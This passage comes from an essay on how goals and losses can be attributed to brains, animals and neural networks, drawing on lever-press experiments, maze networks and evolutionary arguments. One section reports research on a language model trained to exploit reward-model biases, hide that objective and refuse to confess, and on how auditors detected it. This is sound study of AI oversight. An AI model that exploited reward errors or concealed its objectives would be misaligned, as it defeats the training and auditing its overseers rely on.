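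The attribution should also predict something not used to construct it. Wajnerman Paz (2017) describes in *Pluralistic Mechanism* a calculation by Attwell and Laughlin about neurons that represent 100 conditions. Each cell uses energy *R* at rest, and each active cell uses a further *A*. With one cell per condition, the total energy is 100*R* + *A*. If a pair of active cells represents each condition, 15 cells are enough, since they form 105 pairs, and the total is 15*R* + 2*A*. With three active at a time, 10 cells are enough, and the total is 10*R* + 3*A*.

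When *A* equals *R*, the totals are 101*R*, 17*R* and 13*R*, so triples use less energy than pairs. Active neurons use more energy when they fire faster. At *A* = 6.4*R*, pairs use 27.8*R* and triples 29.2*R*, so pairs use less. Attributing energy saving to these neurons therefore lets us predict that populations that have to fire faster will keep fewer cells active at once, and we can test that prediction.

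Evolutionary biologists use as-if goals in much the same way, according to *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner, 2019). The goal defines an optimum, which biologists use to make predictions without supposing that any trait has quite reached it. Gardner accepts two attributions when they make the same predictions. For example, one can view a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium as pursuing its own genetic interests or as part of the body's response to infection, and the predictions coincide because the body's cells are clones. Accepting both seems right as long as the predictions coincide in every condition that anyone might test, whereas the corridor rewards gave the same predictions only until the discount changed.

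The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has called such talk of agendas and strategies "something of a trap", and Veit (2021) defends the warning in *Agential thinking*. Veit defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice in order to achieve a goal. To attribute a loss is to claim less, since the weights that a learning rule adjusts don't choose anything. But it is easy to slide from one claim to the other.

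If a loss shaped a system, a different loss should have produced a different system. Engineers can test this by changing the loss and retraining the network. The test is harder to run on an animal. An experimenter can change which lever delivers juice, but that changes the animal's surroundings, not how its internal reward signal responds to juice.

The last requirement is a mechanism that carries the teaching signal. A marble in a bowl settles where its potential energy is lowest. This description passes the other tests because it is simple, it predicts where new marbles will stop, and tilting the bowl changes where they stop. It explains where the marble comes to rest, but it doesn't make the marble a learner, because nothing in the marble changes according to how well it did last time. We can say that a circuit learned by lowering a loss only if there is some mechanism by which its performance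 affects its connections.

### Structuring causes and "why" explanations

A loss that passes these tests explains how a system came to be organised as it is, but it doesn't necessarily explain what triggers the system's behaviour at a given moment. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A *triggering cause* comes just before an effect and regularly leads to it. A *structuring cause* is whatever made the trigger have that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

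When the plankton classifier labels a photograph "copepod", the photograph is the triggering cause. The training is a structuring cause, because it is why photographs like this one produce that label. Dretske's distinction differs from Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. For example, a gosling follows a farmer when the farmer walks away, which is the triggering cause. The attachment the gosling formed after hatching is a structuring cause, but it is also a proximate cause because it formed during the gosling's own life.

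A loss explains more of a learner's structure when it rules out more alternatives. In the earlier example of a two-weight network that should learn to multiply its input by 1, any pair of weights with *w*₁*w*₂ = 1 minimizes the loss. Ordinary gradient descent from (0.4, 1) ends near (0.82, 1.23), and from (1, 0.4) it ends near (1.23, 0.82). The loss explains why the product is 1, but only the starting weights explain which weight is larger.

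Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, base an account of explanation on this difference. They picture all possible settings of a system as a landscape, where height shows how well each setting performs the task. If there is one peak, or if all the good solutions resemble one another, then a system that performs the task had to turn out roughly as it did, and the task explains why it has this form. If there are many distant peaks, the observed form is mostly an accident of history.

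Cao and Yamins's main case is a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its designers gave it no data from brains, yet its internal units came to resemble neurons in the visual system. Cao and Yamins take this as a sign that the task strongly constrains its solutions. The inference is reasonable, but the designers also chose the network's layered architecture with the visual system in mind, so the task may not fully explain the resemblance.

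The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that some "why" explanations in neuroscience don't describe mechanisms. Her example is normalization, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Different circuits carry out this computation in the retina, the visual and auditory cortex and the fly's sense of smell, so no single circuit can explain why it is so common. Chirimuuta's explanation is that normalization is an efficient way to process information. She argues that this meets the mechanists' own test for an explanation, because it answers questions about what would happen if things were different. If the task or the input changed, the best computation would change as well.

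Wajnerman Paz makes two replies for the mechanists. The first is that normalization meets demands about as varied as the circuits that perform it. It adjusts sensitivity in the retina, for example, and keeps a smell recognisable at different concentrations in the fly, so a single demand doesn't explain why normalization is so widespread either. The second is that showing a strategy to be optimal explains a neuron's behaviour only if the neuron uses that strategy, and checking whether it does requires describing how the neuron works. Fuentes (2023), in *Efficient Mechanisms*, accepts this and combines both kinds of explanation, with one part covering how a mechanism performs its function and the other why it performs it that way.

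For losses, the mechanists have the stronger argument. The energy calculation shows which code would use the least energy, but a population of neurons might use another code, or might use that one for an unrelated reason. Chirimuuta is still right that a list of circuits would not explain why such different circuits perform the same computation.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha credits an organism with a goal only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits serve one end. Gardner disagrees with much of Okasha's book but accepts a similar limit for groups. A group can count as an agent that maximizes its fitness only where selection within the group is absent or negligible, as it is among clones.

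A similar condition applies to losses. Suppose one part of a network adjusts a number *x* to reduce its distance from *y*, while another part adjusts *y* to increase that distance. Their losses are (*x* − *y*)²/2 and −(*x* − *y*)²/2. When each part follows the gradient of its own loss, both *x* and *y* change at the rate *y* − *x*. If *x* starts at 0 and *y* at 1, both rise forever and the gap stays at 1, so neither part reduces its loss. The function *x*² − *y*² does fall the whole time, but it is unrelated to what either part is adjusting toward, so saying that the network "minimizes *x*² − *y*²" would be true without explaining anything.

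A system can also have abilities it was not specifically optimized for. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a heater. The model accounts for the heat but doesn't explain why the bulb has a thin wire inside a glass tube. Elber-Dorozko also argues that because human brains did not evolve to play chess, a program optimized only for chess is unlikely to work the way a player's brain does. Years of practice are a learning process too, but they act on a brain that was already organized for other things.

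### An image classifier

The plankton classifier's loss passes every test as an explanation of its training. It is a short formula that directly drove every update, and it lets us predict which kinds of mistake training will allow. Suppose one version of the classifier has losses of 1.0 and 1.0 on two photographs, and another has 0.1 and 1.8. The second has the lower average, 0.95, so ordinary training favours it. If the engineers had squared each photograph's loss before averaging, the averages would be 1.0 and about 1.6, and training would favour the first. Squaring the losses should therefore produce a classifier with fewer large errors and more moderate ones.

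The ambiguity of objectives matters little here because the loss is on record, though someone with only the finished weights might be unable to recover it. If the classifier could also separate sharp photographs from blurred ones, it would be a mistake to credit it with a loss for sharpness, since that ability could be a side effect of learning to recognise copepods.

### A reward-learning circuit

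In a brain circuit the teaching signal itself is in question. Bredenberg works through a rule called REINFORCE, which changes a connection roughly in proportion to

*R* · ξ · *x*,

where *R* is the reward, *x* is the activity of the incoming cell, and ξ is the amount by which the receiving neuron happened to fire above its expected level. If a chance burst of firing tends to precede reward, the active connections grow stronger. Averaged over many trials, this follows the gradient of expected reward, even though each connection needs only local activity and one number that the whole circuit shares.

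Neurons that release chemicals such as acetylcholine over a wide area could broadcast that number. An experimenter can silence or stimulate them and see whether learning stops or improves. Bredenberg thinks a positive result would rule out learning rules that need no feedback, and those that need more detailed feedback, but would not single out REINFORCE. The mechanism limits which objectives are plausible. A broadcast number can signal that juice arrived, but it is hard to see what would compute a number that depended on the activity of every neuron in the circuit. REINFORCE also learns very slowly when many neurons contribute to the reward or when the reward comes late.

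Even if the experiment shows that the circuit learns from reward, it may not show which reward. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that some learners given an extra potential-based reward make the same updates as learners that get no extra reward but start with different estimates. This can happen in the corridor with temporal-difference learners, whose error is the reward plus 0.9 times the estimate for the next place, minus the estimate for the present one. One learner gets the plain reward and starts with an estimate of 1 at B and 0 elsewhere. Its error is 0.9 on the first step and 0 on entering the goal. Another starts with estimates of 0 everywhere and gets an extra reward based on a potential of 1 at B. Its errors are also 0.9 and 0.

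The two learners produce the same error signal for as long as they learn, so even a perfect recording of it would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, one would have to measure the reward before it is compared with the animal's expectation, or find out what the animal expected at the start. There can therefore be good evidence that a circuit learns from reward while the claim that it is rewarded for reaching B remains a guess.

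### The whole brain

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed three hypotheses about the brain as a whole:

1. The brain optimizes cost functions (another name for losses).
2. The cost functions differ between brain areas and change during development.
3. The optimization takes place within an architecture that already suits the problems the animal faces.

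They saw that the first hypothesis risks being empty, since physicists can describe the laws of motion as minimizing a quantity too. So they made it more specific by adding two claims that could be false. One is that the brain has powerful methods of credit assignment, which means working out how each neuron, even one many layers from the output, contributed to a result. The other is that evolution has tuned which cost functions the brain uses.

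Credit assignment is harder to establish. In a layered network, the gradient for an early connection depends on the strength of later connections, and Bredenberg notes that there is no evidence that any feedback pathway has access to those strengths. Marblestone and colleagues list several circuits that could approximate the gradient, which makes their hypothesis possible but doesn't show that the brain works this way. Some learning may not fit the description. Bredenberg and Savin point out that in one classic model of memory, learning is useful because it creates a set of stable activity patterns, and the learning rule doesn't directly minimize an objective.

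The second hypothesis, if true, undermines talk of a single loss for the whole brain. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that an area for recognising faces might first learn from a crude built-in cue, such as two dots above a line, and later from signals about social reward. One could ask at each stage what the loss predicts and what delivers the signal, and have a good answer for one stage but a poor one for the next. The sum of all the losses would explain something only if learning in the separate areas tended to lower it. The losses of the two parts that adjusted *x* and *y* always sum to zero, so learning can't lower their sum.

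## How can one find out which goal a system pursues?

A rat that presses a lever for food may represent the food and want it, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger a movement that was rewarded before. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the lever keeps delivering food the rat likes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that would affect the rat's behaviour under only one of them.

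### Making the food less attractive

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for goal-directed action, which Okasha discusses. The action must depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal and on whether the action causes that outcome.

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal still wants what an action used to bring. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design. Rodents learn to press a lever for food pellets. Experimenters then put half of them off the pellets, by letting them eat their fill or by conditioning an aversion, while the other half go through the same procedure with a different food. Finally, all the rodents get the lever back, but pressing it delivers nothing, so they can't learn during the test that it now produces something unpleasant. If the rodents that were put off the pellets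 press less than the others, they have probably combined two things they learned separately: the lever leads to pellets, and pellets are no longer attractive.

A rat that has just eaten might also press less because it is full. The experiment in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controlled for this by feeding the mice before both tests. Before one test they drank the flavour of liquid food that the lever had delivered, and before the other they drank about the same amount of a different flavour. After limited training, the mice pressed less when they had just drunk the lever's flavour, so they had been pressing for something more specific than food.

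Longer training can change the result. In 1982, Christopher Adams let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing a lever and others 500, then devalued the food. The rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less, but those that had earned 500 pressed as much as if the food had kept its value. Other researchers later found the same effect in human adults. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. It is a policy without a pursued goal. A learner could acquire one by storing a single number for how well pressing had gone, with no record of what pressing produced.

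Overtraining doesn't always produce habits. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some, even after at least 100 training sessions. Some rats became more habitual over time and others less. According to Dickinson, habits form because an animal that presses at a high, steady rate hardly ever finds out what happens when it doesn't press, and so loses track of what pressing causes. In an experiment consistent with this, preschool children watched one of two video clips until they were tired of it. Those who had trained by choosing between two actions then picked the action that led to the other clip. Those who had trained on one action at a time picked both equally, although they had performed the actions just as often during training. The variety of an animal's experience may therefore matter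 more for habit formation than the number of rewards.

### Changing what the lever does

Experimenters can also leave the food as attractive as before and change its connection to the lever. Suppose each press has a 1 in 20 chance of delivering a pellet, a schedule that the researchers in *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* used with rats. One measure of how much pressing matters is

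Δ*P* = *P*(pellet | press) − *P*(pellet | no press).

At first Δ*P* is 0.05. If the experimenter starts delivering pellets with the same probability when the rat isn't pressing, Δ*P* falls to 0, even though a press produces a pellet as often as before. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers that produced different foods, and the experimenters also delivered one of the foods without a press. A rat that represents what its actions cause should press that food's lever less. A learner that only strengthens whatever precedes reward should change its behavior less.

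The THC experiment also swapped the levers' rewards, so that the lever that had produced a sweet drink now produced grain pellets and vice versa, and then repeated the devaluation test. A rat that had learned the new rewards would avoid the opposite lever from before.

Dickinson argues that rats meet both of his criteria. Okasha finds the causal criterion too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to work out what would happen if it acted differently. This seems right, and it means that passing a contingency test is stronger evidence for a goal than failing one is against it.

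### Spiders that lose sight of their prey

It is harder to say whether *Portia* spiders have goals. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews an experiment that the rule of thumb about horizontal lines doesn't easily explain. From the top of a tower, each spider could see two boxes, one with lures made from prey spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. To reach the lures, it had to climb down, walk away from them and find the start of the correct raised path. After it left the top of the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes. Of 266 spiders, 251 took the path to where the lures had been, although none had experience with the apparatus. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a similar result in 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders.

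A rule that used only the spider's current view couldn't produce this, since both boxes were empty by the time it chose. But the spider might have used such a rule earlier, while on the tower. It could follow horizontal lines with its eyes from the prey back to the start of a path, and then remember only where to start walking. Cross and colleagues argue that the spiders plan, and the experiment shows that they retain information about the route as they climb down the tower. It doesn't show whether they still represent the prey as their goal. One could investigate this by letting a spider scan the route, then giving it a reason to avoid that prey and seeing whether it still took the path.

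### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Researchers can use a devaluation test to answer one question about one outcome, whereas with *inverse rational control* they try to estimate many of an animal's beliefs and preferences at once from its behaviour. They assume that the animal acts optimally given its beliefs about the task, even if those beliefs are wrong. The neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow explains the method in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. Researchers take a family of artificial agents, each of which behaves optimally for a different imagined world, and find the one that best matches the animal. They then attribute that agent's beliefs and preferences to the animal.

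Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried this on a simulated forager that could open two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared in each box, and a coloured display gave an unreliable hint about whether any was there. Opening a box cost 0.3 of a food reward, and each step of travel cost 0.2. The forager had some false beliefs, such as that food appeared in the first box with probability 0.2 per time step when the true figure was 0.15. Given its belief *b* about the boxes, it chose action *a* with probability proportional to

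exp(*Q*(*b*, *a*)/τ),

where *Q* is the reward it expected in the long run and τ sets how random its choices are. At the value they used, τ = 0.2, a forager choosing between two actions would pick one that was better by 0.3 about 82% of the time.

Wu and colleagues used 5,000 time steps of behaviour to look for the beliefs and penalties that made the observed actions most probable. The estimates were close, but the estimated forager was more optimistic than the real one about finding food and had a higher penalty for opening a box. These errors offset each other enough that a simulation with the estimated values behaved much like the original.

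For example, suppose food is worth 1 to two foragers. The first thinks food is present with probability 0.6 and loses 0.3 by looking for it, so it expects to gain 0.3. The second thinks the probability is 0.8 and loses 0.5 by looking, so it expects the same gain. If both then see the food, their expected gains become 0.7 and 0.5, so an experimenter can tell them apart by varying the evidence. Even someone who knew a forager's beliefs exactly would face the ambiguity about rewards in the corridor example.

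*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) extends the method to recordings of neural activity, and reports that it recovered the beliefs, rewards and task-related neural dynamics of simulated agents. But simulated agents satisfy the rationality assumption by design. Pitkow says researchers can't assume this of animals, though they often do. The method finds a best-matching agent for any behaviour, and for Adams's overtrained rats that might be an agent that still valued the food. Inverse rational control is therefore more useful for working out the details of a goal once something like a devaluation test has shown that there is one.

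### Editing a maze-solving network

Researchers can record and change every number inside a trained network, but they have no such complete access to a rat's brain. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in simulated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a small region at the top right. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Going to the corner is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

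Mini and colleagues first tried to predict which way the network would go in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a prediction from three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the walking distance. Whether the network pursues the cheese or the corner therefore depends partly on the maze.

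Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, by marking where the cheese is.

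Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the network to the corresponding place in the maze, past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. In small mazes without cheese, the network headed straight for the chosen place with an average probability per step of 0.647 when one channel was edited and 0.695 when all eleven were. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

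The edit changes something like the network's belief about where the cheese is. The network's path changes too, which is good evidence that reaching the cheese is one of its goals. But the experiment didn't give the network a different goal, and it explains little about why the corner attracts it.

### Goals in language models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on small grid mazes written out as text. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes. Someone judging from behaviour alone could take such mistakes for a lack of interest in the goal when they really come from a lack of ability.

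One experiment by Arghal and colleagues works much like a contingency test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key every time. It could have been pursuing the key only to open the door, or pursuing keys for their own sake. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. The model therefore pursued the key mostly to open the door, but sometimes still pursued it when there was no door to open.

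Arghal and colleagues also trained *probes*, small programs meant to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover the model's next few moves and a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with these maps, which suggests that some mistakes came from a wrong map rather than from pursuing a different goal. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so stronger evidence comes from changing the internal state and seeing how the network's behavior changes.

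*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that writes code. The researchers gave it lists of subtasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome, and examined its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier parts of a text to the current position. The combined output of 122 heads encoded the next subtask. The researchers could turn this output into a correct description of the subtask about 90% of the time, three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began the relevant code.

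They also copied the encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, where it triggered the same operation in up to 96% of cases, although the C++ code for that operation is different. This is strong evidence that the encoding represents the operation rather than the words to write, though another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones. The encoding is also redundant, like the maze network's record of the cheese. When the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the task description, the model could still do most of the subtasks, but cutting off 250 heads sharply reduced its success.

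Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code so far and works out what remains, rather than holding a subtask in mind the way a person might. When they changed what the attention heads read from the instructions partway through a subtask, the model switched to another one. The researchers knew what to look for because these goals were all written in the prompt, but a goal that nobody has written down is harder to find.

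### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether people could find such a goal. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the training worked and repeated a version of it on another model, Llama 3.3 70B.

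First, the model learned from made-up documents that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for unnecessary decimal places. In the original experiment, further training on example answers and by reinforcement learning then taught it to exploit many of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. One of the 52 biases was to give a very low score to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so the model's objective included hiding that objective.

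The researchers left five of the biases out of the later training, which helps distinguish a goal from a set of habits. A model that had only learned to add chocolate and decimals would have no reason to exploit a bias it had read about, but a model trying to please reward models would. In the replication, training the model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones made it exploit the held-out biases more often too. Training it only to imitate high-scoring answers generalized worse. The result supports a common goal, but the documents described the held-out biases, so the model might instead have learned to act like the AI systems it read about. Experiments that change a model's beliefs about what earns reward can test this more directly.

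Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and they used a mix of conversation, searches of the data and analysis of the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

Talking to the replicated model was also of little use once Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it not to confess. It almost never confessed, even when the questioner knew the secret. The researchers then broke its internal activity into features and found one that was active when the model mentioned a country's population, recommended a film or exploited several other biases, and also when it processed the documents about reward models. But in the original Llama model, this feature responded to chemistry and technology as well, and the researchers don't know whether finding it would have led a team to the objective.

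*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic later gave the original challenge to AI agents. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Even at that rate, an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. If an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a hidden goal, and the method finds such goals 42% of the time with no false alarms, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 37%.

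The agents' successes depended on tools for searching the training data and examining internal activity. In *AuditBench* (2026), which covers 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, agents instead did best with tools that only query the model from outside. The best method therefore probably depends on what is hidden and how well. A goal that arose by accident might be harder to find than the one Anthropic planted, since the training data probably wouldn't contain documents describing it.

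### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that a goal can always be described in more detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. Behaviour is even harder to interpret when several agents interact, since a mouse that walks away from the cheese could be bluffing a rival. They also doubt that internal states can show which goal a system pursues, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a mouse might reach cheese while representing only something yellow.

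Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a classifier's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The classifiers sorted data points and didn't pursue goals, so the probes tested only for traces of a training task. Weights are also a poor place to look. In the earlier two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both multiply the input by 1, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both multiply it by −1. No straight line separates the two pairs, although the product of the weights always identifies the task. The nonlinear probes failed too, but they had at most 1,000 examples to learn from, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes' limitations might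 be to blame. Running a classifier on a few labelled points would probably have revealed its task.

Their point about different mechanisms is a good argument against a goal detector that would work on any system. It is weaker against the maze and coding experiments, in which researchers studied one network's activity while it was running and then changed it. The example of the mouse that looks for something yellow is a reason to experiment, since one could offer the mouse a yellow block and a piece of white cheese and see which it chooses.

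Each experiment rules out only some descriptions of a goal, so the problem of detail remains. The mice that drank two flavours were not pressing just for calories, but nobody tested whether they would have accepted the same flavour from another brand. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. For most purposes, a few distinctions are enough. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot needs to know whether it pursues a clean floor or grams of dust in its bin, and can find out by leaving it alone with a full bin and a clean floor.

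## Do animals and people pursue reproductive fitness?

Eating, mating and escaping predators generally raised an animal's fitness in the environment where its species evolved. An animal that wanted food and sex would therefore have behaved much like one that wanted descendants. To tell which it wants, we can look at what it does when food or sex no longer leads to descendants.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) write in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature that evolved by natural selection because it solved some problem for the organism's ancestors, such as a taste for sugar or a fear of snakes. An organism executes its adaptations whatever its surroundings. This is usually good for its fitness if the surroundings resemble those of its ancestors, but may not be if they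 differ.

This thesis was a reply to researchers who described people and animals as striving for fitness. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, for example, had suggested that the varied social systems within a species all come from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected that an animal could not operate by such a rule, just as a chess player could not play by the single rule "win", because the rule specifies a result but doesn't help to choose what to do.

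The thesis that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness makes a falsifiable claim, that fitness is not among the outcomes an organism represents and acts on. If it were, an organism that learned that some activity no longer led to offspring should lose interest in it, like a rat that stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. This claim still allows us to describe organisms as if they had fitness as a goal. A chess program can be said to aim at winning even though it just executes instructions, and "executing adaptations" and "maximizing fitness" may likewise describe the same behaviour at two levels.

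### Cues without offspring

An oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own, as the biologist Niko Tinbergen described in the mid-twentieth century. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it triggers a stronger response than the natural object does. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported a similar effect in male Australian jewel beetles, which tried to mate with discarded brown beer bottles whose colour and bumpy glass resemble a female's wing covers.

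These cases fit the thesis, but they don't rule out the alternative, because a beetle that wanted offspring and mistook the bottle for a female would do the same thing. People are better evidence, because they often know that a cue is misleading. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives the examples of saccharin, which tastes nutritious but isn't, erotic magazines, and narcotics, which produce feelings that once came only from activities that helped people reproduce. People who put saccharin in their coffee usually choose it because it has no calories.

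Drug use can also reduce reproductive fitness. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both of which had arrived recently. The anthropologist Robert Bailey, whose work Symons cites, knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back, for a supply that would last 12 hours. Smoking visibly damaged their health. The men who smoked were also poorer, and poorer men were less likely to find wives.

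A cue can also put people off a suitable partner. Unrelated children who grew up together in small groups on Israeli kibbutzim showed little sexual interest in one another as adults. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism that treats closeness in early childhood as a sign of kinship, which it generally was among our ancestors. The mechanism still operated even though the kibbutz children knew who their parents were.

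### Family size

Contraception is stronger evidence still, because people use it to have sex without reproducing. Symons points out that most people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and that they realize this because they know of couples with ordinary means who have very large families. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family when Tooby and Cosmides were writing, and hardly anyone else tried to copy them.

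Family sizes have continued to fall since then. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world average at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of countries and areas were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. Nearly a fifth, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, were below 1.4.

In Sweden, growing up in a small family went with better school results and higher incomes, but the parents of small families ended up with fewer descendants in the long run. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) reports this from records of about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. The result counts against the explanation that small families maximize fitness because parents can spend more on each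 child, and those children might then have more children of their own. The study covers only one country, but a wealthy country is where this explanation should work best.

Another explanation is that people judge their resources by outdated cues. The anthropologists Paul Turke and Patricia Draper suggested that a prosperous woman who lives far from her relatives may feel poorer than a woman with little money and a large family nearby, because help from kin was once the resource that mattered. Tooby and Cosmides find this promising. If it is right, low fertility results from an adaptation that once adjusted family size sensibly.

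### Why selection would install other goals

An action's effects on fitness come too late to guide the action. A forager can taste whether a fruit is sweet, but she can't perceive how eating it will affect her number of grandchildren. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that any goal an animal plans for has to be defined by cues that correlated with fitness in the past.

She couldn't learn the effects by trial and error either, because they are small compared with chance variation. Suppose people average two children, with a variance of two, and some habit raises the average by 1%, to 2.02. To detect that difference with reasonable confidence, she would have to compare about 40,000 people who have the habit with 40,000 who don't. Selection can favour such a habit because it acts on many individuals over many generations. Cosmides and Tooby (1994) write in *Origins of domain specificity* that selection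 "counts up" the results.

Other people may not be reliable teachers. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when

*C* < *rB*,

where *C* is the cost to the helper's reproduction, *B* is the benefit to the relative's, and *r* measures how closely they are related. For full siblings, *r* is ½. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman one child and give him 1.5 more. His benefit counts for 0.75 from her side, so selection favours refusing. From the brother's side, her cost counts for only 0.5 against his gain of 1.5. Their mother is equally related to both and should compare 1.5 with 1. Selection should therefore have given both of them a tendency to urge her to help. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that she could not learn Hamilton's rule from her own experience or from her family, so an inherited mechanism has to make her behave roughly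 in line with it.

Tooby and Cosmides go further and argue that no device could, even in principle, maximize fitness under all circumstances, because any cue that predicts success in one environment could predict failure in another, as growing up together did on the kibbutz. This is a good argument against a perfect maximizer, but it doesn't rule out an animal that pursues fitness and often gets it wrong. A person who has learned some genetics can estimate how many descendants a plan would leave, and could make that number her goal. We still need to explain why selection didn't give everyone that goal.

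### From genes to goals

Part of the answer is that genes can't specify a finished mind. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, compares the size of the genome with the size of a wiring diagram. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries at most 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and it takes about 37 bits to pick out one of them as the target of a connection. With 1,000 connections per neuron, a full list would need

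10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could easily hold the whole list. A human genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead, such as which types of cell should connect to which. Zador thinks these rules are rich enough to make a great deal of animal behaviour innate.

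Limited space in the genome doesn't by itself explain why fitness isn't the goal, because "have many descendants" is a very short instruction. Connecting that instruction to anything in the brain is harder. Sugar receptors develop in a predictable place on the tongue, so genes can help wire them to circuits that reinforce eating. But a child learns the idea of a grandchild through experience, and the neurons involved probably differ from person to person, so it is hard to see how genes could attach a desire to that idea directly.

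Genes can instead specify a rule and leave part of it to be learned, as with the rule by which a gosling picks its parent. Young rats learn what to eat in a similar way. Tooby and Cosmides mention that a rat will accept an unfamiliar food after smelling it on another rat's mouth, but not after smelling it elsewhere on the other rat's body.

### Which reward serves fitness best?

Suppose that natural selection determines the reward an animal is born with, and the rest is left to learning. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that a learner can end up fitter when its reward is something other than fitness, even if it can observe its fitness at every step.

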